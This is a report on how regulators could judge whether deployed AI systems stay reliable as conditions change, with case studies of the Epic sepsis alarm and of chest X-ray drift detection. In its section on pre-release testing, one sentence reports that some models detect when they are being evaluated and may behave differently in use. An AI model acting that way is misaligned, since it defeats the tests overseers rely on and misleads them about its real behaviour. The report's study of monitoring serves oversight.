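# How regulators could assess whether deployed AI systems stay reliable when conditions change

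## What it means for a deployed AI system to stay reliable

A deployed AI system is reliable if it performs as required, for a stated time, under stated conditions. Developers usually check performance before release by running the system on cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The score measures performance on those cases at the time of the test. After release, a hospital may admit different patients, a supplier may replace a piece of software, or users may find a purpose for the system that its developer did not intend. Performance can then fall even though the model that makes the predictions has not changed.

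The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a bank. One firm can be both, as when a bank builds its own credit model. The regulator is the public authority that can ask either for evidence and, where the law allows, order that the system be corrected or withdrawn.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

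Much of the vocabulary comes from two sources. The first is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a joint standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, known in the field by its number, 22989. The second is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its definitions appear in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). NIST is now revising the framework.

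ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and the responsible committee repeats this wording in a later proposal for a new standard, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024). NIST, drawing on a different ISO/IEC document, defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The NIST wording is more useful to a regulator because it requires someone to specify what the system must do, for how long, and in what conditions. These operating conditions are the users, inputs, places and circumstances for which the provider declares the system fit. If the provider leaves them out, nobody can say what would count against the claim that the system is reliable.

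NIST defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". A draft standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), uses the phrase "under any circumstances", which no system could satisfy if taken literally. The draft makes the definition workable by dividing robustness into two kinds. For a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany, in-domain robustness covers difficult conditions within the intended range, such as a cheap microphone or background chatter. Out-of-distribution robustness covers conditions beyond that range, such as Austrian German. Testing on Austrian speech does not commit the provider to serving Austrians, but it lets users know how the system will perform on their speech.

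*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives a definition that is easier to apply: a robustness test examines whether a system or its components "maintain specified acceptable behaviour under defined changes". Someone must write down both the acceptable level and the changes before the test begins. This report uses "robustness" in the same sense, to mean that performance stays at an acceptable level when inputs or surroundings differ from those expected.

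The definitions differ on resilience. ISO/IEC 22989 emphasizes recovery after an incident. NIST also counts a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected changes in its environment or use, or keep its functions through change "and degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". But the next paragraph of the same NIST chapter returns to the recovery sense, defining resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". NIST's general glossary of security terms combines the two senses, describing the ability to "withstand and recover rapidly from disruptions".

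Systems engineers outside AI also define resilience broadly. A draft from ISO/IEC (2024) defines it as providing the required capability in the face of adversity, and includes anticipating, adapting to, resisting or quickly recovering from disruption. The finished standard was published as ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering systems resilience concepts* (2026). A note in the draft says that what people require of a system under adversity can differ from what they require of it in normal operation. A delivery robot with a broken camera need only stop somewhere harmless, not complete its delivery. Regulators need this lower requirement written down as well as the normal one.

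Which systems pass an assessment depends on the definition of resilience. Suppose a model loses half a percentage point of accuracy every month. No incident occurs, so there is nothing to recover from, and the model passes a test that covers only recovery. Under the broader definition, it fails once its performance drops below the acceptable level and nothing safe takes its place. This report therefore uses the broader definition, in which resilience means staying acceptable under change, failing safely where that is impossible, and recovering afterwards. Failing safely usually requires a fallback, which is what the system does, or who takes over, when it can no longer perform its task.

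Standards documents disagree about whether reliability is part of robustness or the reverse. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) points out that one ISO/IEC technical report and the draft of ISO/IEC 22989 place reliability and resilience under robustness, while the ISO/IEC quality model for AI places robustness under reliability, alongside fault tolerance and recoverability. Two firms could therefore both hold certificates of "reliability" when only one has tested whether its system recovers. A regulator would probably do better to ask for evidence of particular behaviours, such as recovery, than for evidence of "reliability" or "robustness".

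*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, draws a more practical distinction between auditing whether a system "performs correctly" and auditing whether it "fails safely", with different methods for each. It labels the assessment of resilience "emerging". That label seems right, since work on an ISO/IEC project to supply methods and metrics, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Resilience Assessment of AI Systems* (2025), began on 17 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry (2026).

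### The model and the system around it

Here, a model is the trained part that turns an input into a prediction. An AI system is the complete engineered product that delivers outputs to people, for objectives that people have set. Besides the model, it contains data feeds, the rule that converts a risk score into an alarm, a screen and the machines that run it all. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists cloud servers, processors, tools and classifiers among the components that can cause problems.

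An AI system can fail even if its model is good. For example, if a laboratory starts to send blood results in a new unit and no one updates the data feed, the model will calculate correctly from the wrong numbers. Conversely, a mediocre model may do little harm if a competent person checks each output before acting on it. Rao and colleagues note that benchmarks, the most widely used tool for evaluating AI, do not currently measure some of the cases that arise when a model becomes part of a larger workflow. A regulator therefore learns more about the model than about the system from a benchmark score.

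### Five kinds of change

The simplest change is in the inputs, as when a speech recogniser built for Germany starts to receive calls from Austria, where words and pronunciation differ. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift or loss of performance that develops over time in a deployed system.

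The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change while the inputs look the same, which engineers call concept drift. Suppose a lender's model learned from a decade of low interest rates. When rates rise, an applicant who would once have repaid now defaults, with the same income, debts and credit history. Statistical comparisons of new inputs with old ones will miss this change. To detect it, the lender needs to check the model's output against the correct answer, called the ground truth, which can take years to arrive for a loan. ISO/IEC 22989 also cautions that the label in a dataset does not always match the real-world value.

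A system's reliability can also change when it is used differently. The ISO/IEC draft on neural networks gives the example of a speech system intended for equal numbers of men and women, which a deployer then uses where 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose the system recognizes 95% of men's words correctly and 85% of women's (invented figures). Its average accuracy would rise from 90% to 93%, or fall to 87% if 80% of the speakers were women. These changes come entirely from the mix of speakers, since the model handles each voice exactly as before. Giving a system a new purpose is a larger change of the same sort.

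A software or supplier update alters the system itself. For example, an engineer may move a neural network to chips that store numbers less precisely, which the same draft warns can affect robustness. Deployers often have little say in these updates. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before those features went live.

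The last category is infrastructure faults, such as a lost connection between a sensor and the computer that runs the model. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which covers AI spread across many local devices, distinguishes these faults from concept drift. The established engineering discipline of fault tolerance mostly assumes that failures are known and remedies are relatively fixed. For example, a spare server can take over after a crash, but it doesn't fix concept drift because it runs the same model and will give the same wrong answers.

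According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), EU and UK financial rules on operational resilience clearly apply to AI, but they are based on the idea that a service is either up or down, and they limit how long it may be down. An AI service that responds promptly but gives wrong answers never reaches that limit.

### An alarm that gets worse without changing

A hypothetical alarm warns hospital staff of a dangerous condition. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it goes off for 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition. Its specificity is 90%, so it stays silent for 90 of every 100 patients who do not. The provider tested it where 20% of patients had the condition, but the hospital now uses it on a ward where 5% do.

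| Per 1,000 patients | Condition in 20% | Condition in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 30% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 88% | 89.5% |

In general, if *p* is the share of patients with the condition, the share of alarms that are right is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

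With *p* at 0.20 this gives 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 67%. With *p* at 0.05 it gives 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or about 30%.

The model, its sensitivity and its specificity are unchanged, but seven in ten of the alarms a nurse answers are now false, up from one in three. Overall accuracy has risen slightly, because the model is more accurate on patients without the condition and they now make up a larger share of the ward. A provider that tracked only accuracy would report an improvement. To get back to two correct alarms in three at the same sensitivity, the provider would have to cut false alarms from 95 to 20 per 1,000 patients, which means a specificity of about 98%.

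Whether the alarm is still reliable depends on the requirement set for it. It is still reliable if the requirement was 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but if two in three alarms had to be correct, it stopped being reliable when it changed wards. A performance threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which a decline must trigger review, correction or withdrawal. The example suggests that the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of level. The calculation is also optimistic, because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant, and both would probably change on a ward with milder cases.

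### Why a test before release cannot settle later reliability

The provider's test of the alarm was sound, but it measured performance on one group of patients, and the hospital later had a different group. A tester who knew about the ward could have calculated the 30% figure beforehand, so tests can cover changes that somebody foresees, but not unforeseen ones.

Rao and colleagues add that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. They also note that many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input, so a single good run is weak evidence of reliability. Researchers have also found models that can detect when they are being evaluated, and these models may behave differently in use. The last two points apply mainly to generative AI, the study's main focus, and less to a simple alarm that always gives the same score for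 the same readings.

Reliability is also defined over a period of time, and at release most of that period lies ahead. The 2024 ISO/IEC proposal distinguishes testing, which determines whether an output matches the expected one, from reliability assessment, which uses records of past failures to estimate how confident one can be that the system will run without failure for a specified period. Before release there are few, if any, such records from real use. Even later, estimates based on past failures hold only if conditions stay much the same, which is uncertain.

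A weakness of the proposal is that it excludes the factual correctness of outputs from reliability assessment, even though it cites the clause of 22989 under which a reliable system gives the required predictions "consistently correctly". If a wrong output does not count as a failure, the hospital alarm could send staff to the wrong bed seven times in ten without recording a failure.

The test before release is still necessary. It supplies the baseline, and without a baseline nobody can show that performance has declined.

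### What a regulator can examine

A regulator has four sources of evidence: test results, documents and processes, monitoring records, and incident reports.

Test results are the easiest to compare, particularly if the provider repeats the same test after an update. But they cover only the conditions the testers chose.

One kind of evidence is a firm's documents and processes, including the declared operating conditions, the performance thresholds, the fallback and the name of the person who may switch the system off. The NIST and ISO risk-management standards deal largely with this kind of evidence. It can show that a firm has no plan for a decline in performance, which is useful to know early, but a firm with an excellent plan may still have a failing system.

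Monitoring records come closest to showing whether a system works now. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of a system in real use, and Rao and colleagues sort it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The difference between functionality and operations matters most here. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, while operational monitoring checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. A regulator who receives only operational records would see perfect uptime for the hospital alarm, even if it no longer worked as intended.

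Such records are often hard to obtain. Workshop participants told NIST that it is often unclear what to monitor and how. The developer of a general-purpose model may also not know how people use it unless a deployer tracks this and shares the information. Activity logs can contain personal data that a firm may not lawfully share without consent. A regulator may therefore have to ask the provider and the deployer separately and combine what they supply.

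Incident reports record actual failures and can reveal ones that no tester imagined, but they are a poor measure of how often systems fail. Rao and colleagues found that public incident databases each use their own criteria, that no central body collects reports, and that some practitioners do not know where to send one. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A low count can mean few failures or few reports, and calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times people used the system. If the alarm missed a patient, someone might well report it, but the 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients would probably go unreported because each takes only a few minutes of a nurse's time.

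## A sepsis alarm that performed worse in hospitals than its developer reported

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment improves the odds of survival, so hospitals want an alarm that warns staff before the condition is obvious. One of the most widely used alarms, the Epic Sepsis Model, runs inside the electronic health record software that its developer, Epic Systems, sells to a large share of US hospitals.

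The original version is a fairly simple statistical model that adds up weighted items from a patient's record. Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence that it worked. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that the tool did not have to pass US Food and Drug Administration review, and that nobody had to report poor care caused by faulty AI to a central body.

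### The 2021 validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the alarm at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had supplied none of the data used to build it. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%).

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

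Michigan sent an alert when a patient's score was 6 or more, which happened in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they instead reassessed a patient every time the score reached 6, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would make 109 assessments per case.

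The study also compared the alarm with clinicians' existing practice, which is probably the most useful comparison for a regulator. The alarm caught 843 cases, but 660 of those patients received antibiotics in time anyway. It could have sped up treatment for the other 183, or one patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, gave two reasons why Epic's figures were so much better. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US public health agencies. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. Both AUCs may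 therefore be correct, since they measure performance against different definitions of sepsis.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions. According to Healthcare Innovation, a spokesperson said the system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. The spokesperson cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic also objected that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms.

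The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The claim about deaths is harder to dismiss, because the Michigan study did not measure whether the alarm saved lives. But the Prisma study compared patients before and after the alarm was introduced and used billing codes to identify sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that staff watching for sepsis also diagnose milder cases. The death rate among diagnosed patients can then fall even if the alarm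 saves no lives.

### The alarm during the first COVID-19 wave

The Michigan data end before the pandemic, so drift during the pandemic cannot explain the low figures. A different problem appeared when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, at most one per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
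|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share in the last row jumped partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If all 953 alerts had come from the patients who remained, the share would have risen to 14% without any change in the alerts. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%. Sicker patients could account for that, or the model could have been flagging COVID-19 as sepsis. The study cannot separate the two explanations because it did not measure accuracy.

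The University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Singh, who chaired the committee, recalled in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had said the volume of alerts felt untenable.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-signed, called the alerts spurious and said that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. These findings are compatible because, if the scores of all COVID-19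 patients rise by the same amount, their ranking and the AUC within that group stay the same, but many more of them pass the threshold. A regulator who tracked only the AUC could have missed the extra alerts that made the nurses complain.

A hospital can also measure alert volume the same day, without waiting to learn who had sepsis. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case. A performance threshold for alert volume could have triggered a review then.

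### How treatment distorts the evidence

Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. These orders go into the electronic record that supplies the model's inputs, which in the original version include antibiotics. The score can therefore rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the model has received information that gives away the answer.

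To measure the effect, the team evaluated the model three times on the same hospitalisations, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before a clinician's first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

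In the bottom row, 5% of alarms were right, but about 5% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave a nurse almost no information. Someone who saw only the top row would think the model was good.

Leakage explains only part of the decline, because predicting early is also harder. Among the sepsis cases, the record held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders from the current stay. Its AUC fell by 0.09 between the second and third evaluations, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. A rough reading is that the difficulty of early prediction caused more than half of the Epic model's decline and its use of clinicians' orders caused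 the rest, though both made it less useful to hospitals as an early warning.

Treatment can also make a good model look bad. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The warning was correct, but it looks like a false alarm in the records.

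Suppose an alarm goes off for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of them would develop the condition without treatment. Another 10 patients develop it without triggering an alarm. The alarm's true sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and 40% of its alarms are right. If prompt treatment prevents 20 of the 40 cases, an evaluator who counts outcomes will find that only 20% of alarms were right and that sensitivity was 20 out of 30, or 67%. The alarm appears less accurate as treatment becomes more effective. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found the same pattern when they simulated extra treatments on data from a real hospital model. The model's measured performance dropped sharply although its predictions had not changed.

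They also propose a correction, which for the share of correct alarms amounts to

true share = observed share + (cases prevented ÷ number of alarms).

In the example, this gives 20% + 20 ÷ 100 = 40%. Nobody can count prevented cases directly, so the method estimates them from how well the treatment works and how much more of it patients receive after the alarm is introduced. This requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The method so far handles only one prediction per patient, which makes it unsuitable for a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, but that becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues favour randomising whole wards or hospitals, which is costly and can take years.

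With sepsis, the bias can also make the model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 research definition requires organ dysfunction and suspected infection, and researchers usually infer suspicion from orders for antibiotics and cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient can be counted as a sepsis case partly because of the alert, which is then scored as correct. A regulator therefore cannot assume that performance figures from a live alarm are always too low or always too high.

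### The revised model

The 2021 results no longer apply to many hospitals, because Epic released a second version of the alarm in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

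The same study followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the new model locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original model, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. These results are good evidence that Epic fixed much of what was wrong with the original model.

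These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021, though, because the newer studies include emergency patients who soon go home, and a model can easily rank most of them below someone with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and found an AUC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The comparison of both versions on the same patients is fairer.

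False alarms also remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the new model's alarms were correct in the four health systems. The threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught roughly 42% of all cases there, rather than 60%.

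Mass General Brigham ran its copy in silent mode, so clinicians did not see its scores and the alarm could not influence treatment. The AUC varied from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, but in one of their own results the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

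Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable recent result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The model's AUC was 0.86 under the usual method, which uses each patient's highest score. But a nurse receives alerts one at a time, often without knowing whether a higher score will follow. When the researchers judged scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

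Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend doing so. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the AUC to 0.53, because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since an alert ten hours before sepsis counts as false even though a doctor might have found it useful. Still, a hospital should test its muting rule along with the model.

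Epic's position is now close to that of its critics. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported that a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below Epic's own figures. An Epic spokesperson replied that the studies mostly covered first-generation models and that Epic advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally.

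### What a regulator would have needed to see

A regulator who had only Epic's information sheet would have seen an AUC of at least 0.76 and no obvious reason to worry. The missing evidence was local validation, which means testing the alarm on a hospital's own patients before staff rely on it. Performance can differ even between hospitals in the same network. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original model performed worse in hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

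Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians. This keeps the alarm from changing the outcomes, but it does not prevent leakage, because doctors still order antibiotics and the model can use those orders to detect sepsis they already suspect. The regulator should therefore ask for results based only on predictions made before the first clinical order, with the definition of sepsis stated. Hospitals also need to repeat the test because conditions change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives this as one reason for the claim in its title.

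The regulator would also have needed figures on alarm burden: alerts per day, the share of patients who trigger one, and the number of patients staff must assess to find one case. These figures should be based on the alerts staff receive, after any muting. At Michigan, 18% of hospitalisations triggered an alert, which would have given the regulator reason to ask questions well before the pandemic.

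Finally, each hospital should name a person who can stop the alarm. At Michigan, nurses could complain to a committee with the authority to act, and it did so within weeks. Finlayson and colleagues add that staff who report a concern should be told the outcome. The hospital also needs a fallback. In 2020 the fallback was ordinary care, which had been catching most sepsis without the alarm. Stopping the alarm may be harder now. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts.

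## Detecting decline in chest X-ray models during the pandemic

The sepsis alarm attracted attention in April 2020 because nurses were tired of answering it. Errors in a model that reads chest X-rays can be harder to notice, because nobody knows that a finding is wrong or missing until a radiologist looks at the image. Researchers have therefore developed drift detectors, which are statistical tests that compare recent data with older data and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. Most don't need ground truth, which hospitals often lack.

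### An experiment with 239,235 X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. Detection methods have advanced since, but the data remain unusually useful because they include a sudden, real change that radiologists could see. Hazy patches in both lungs, uncommon before March 2020, became frequent, while patients with other diseases stayed away from hospital.

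The team tested a neural network that looked for 14 findings. They had tuned it on 10,000 X-rays from the first half of 2016. The ground-truth labels came from software that extracts the same 14 findings from radiologists' written reports.

One detector compared the images in an older batch with those in a newer one, using a second neural network to compress each image into 512 numbers. Another compared the model's 14 output scores, and the third used both images and scores. All three measured the distance between batches with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. To judge whether the distance was large, each detector repeatedly shuffled the images between the two batches at random and counted how often the shuffled batches were at least as far apart as the real ones. It reported drift if this happened less than 5% of the time.

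The team compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another that began 30 days after the first ended. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Some delay is inevitable with this design because a 30-day batch must include enough new cases to look different. Meanwhile, the model's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed.

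Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift, but a regulator needs to know whether drift is a good proxy for a fall in performance, which the experiment cannot show. The model may have kept working on the 14 findings it was built for. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUC could not show how well the model handled it. The researchers also warn that the change could have affected the software that produced the ground truth.

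They then created artificial changes by replacing between 5% and 50% of a 4,000-image batch with images of patients from a single group. The combined detector picked up the change when 5% of the batch was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed 30%. The younger group made up 6% of patients and the older group 62%, so these changes raised their shares to about 11% and 73%. The detector was also better at detecting extra inpatients (57% of patients) than extra outpatients (19%), so a group's rarity does not fully explain the differences. The researchers could not say why, and they warn that such a detector may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

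The detector's ability to catch drift depended heavily on batch size. When the team replaced images in batches of 500 with extra X-rays of men, the detector never came close to an alarm, even with half the batch replaced. With batches of 4,000, it detected drift once 40% had been replaced. Batches of 500 were enough to detect the effect of COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic changed the X-rays far more than a different ratio of men to women would. A large radiology provider can collect 4,000 images in days, but a small one needs months.

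Averages also hid changes. When the researchers shifted the mix of hospital sites, the model's overall scores changed by less than 3%. Scores for individual findings changed more, but they were noisy, and a person would have to monitor 14 of them.

### Comparing inputs and outputs

Financial firms make a simpler comparison with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts a reference group into bands by score, then checks what share of new cases falls into each band. The index is the sum, over all bands, of

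(new share − reference share) × ln(new share ÷ reference share).

Suppose four bands each held 25% of cases, and they now hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Score band | Reference share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.2 is a significant shift, so this model would trigger a review. But if the model is right 90% of the time in every band, its overall accuracy has stayed at 90%.

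Solozobov (2026) objects in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that the 0.2 rule has no known error rate. In a rough calculation with four bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 3 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two groups. That is 0.006 for two groups of 1,000 but 0.2 for two groups of 30, so a small clinic could regularly exceed the threshold when nothing had changed.

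A detectable change can leave a model's outputs unaffected, although anyone who monitors inputs assumes that changes in them matter to the model. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the numbers inside two chest X-ray models in directions that each model's final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A detector that watched the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that watched five of the outputs raised none. The six alarms were statistically correct but useless as warnings of harm, because no patient's result would have changed.

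The same team applied 30 visible alterations to the images, such as blur, rotation and changes of brightness. The internal detector responded in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%. However, signals based on the outputs predicted how much worse the models' probabilities became, while the internal signals did not. When the researchers measured harm as a loss of AUC, an internal signal predicted it best, so the right detector depends on which kind of failure matters. In 22 of 60 combinations of model and alteration, the stated probabilities matched the outcomes better after the alteration than before. Both models performed below the team's own quality standard on this dataset, which weakens the evidence, though two better models reproduced the contrast between the detectors.

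Comparing outputs seems the better default for a regulator, because outputs reach the patient. But it can miss harmful changes that don't alter the overall pattern of outputs. If a model starts to miss 20 cases of pneumonia a month and wrongly reports 20 others, the number of reported cases stays the same and the detector finds no change.

Neither comparison can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Solozobov injected several kinds of drift into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free signals detected every change that altered the inputs, but none that changed only the link between inputs and fraud. Fraudsters exploit this limitation when they imitate honest customers' spending patterns.

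### Checking a sample against the correct answers

The direct method is to have experts label a sample of recent cases and count the model's errors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should do this as a formal hypothesis test, with the test's error rates fixed in advance. It proposes a deviation test, which checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount since release, and a specification test, which checks whether performance is now below a required minimum. A model released at 92% sensitivity that now achieves 86% fails a deviation test with a tolerance of five points, but passes a specification test with a minimum of 85%. A model that has slipped from 86% to 84% passes the deviation test but fails the specification test, so a regulator probably wants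 both.

The number of labelled cases determines what either test can find. Suppose sensitivity was 90% at release, and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of patients with the disease that it must check is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²,

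where *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one. The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%. With 0.9 and 0.8, the expression in square brackets is (0.493 + 0.337) ÷ 0.1 = 8.30, and its square is 69.

These 69 patients must all have the disease, because sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model detects. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital must label about 1,380 patients to find 69. The hospital cannot save work by checking only the images the model flagged, because the cases the model missed are among the others.

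| What the hospital wants to detect | Patients with the disease | Labelled patients at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 90% to 80% | 69 | 1,380 |
| Fall from 90% to 85% | 253 | 5,060 |
| Fall from 90% to 80%, when the 90% is itself an estimate from an equally large sample | 157 | 3,140 |

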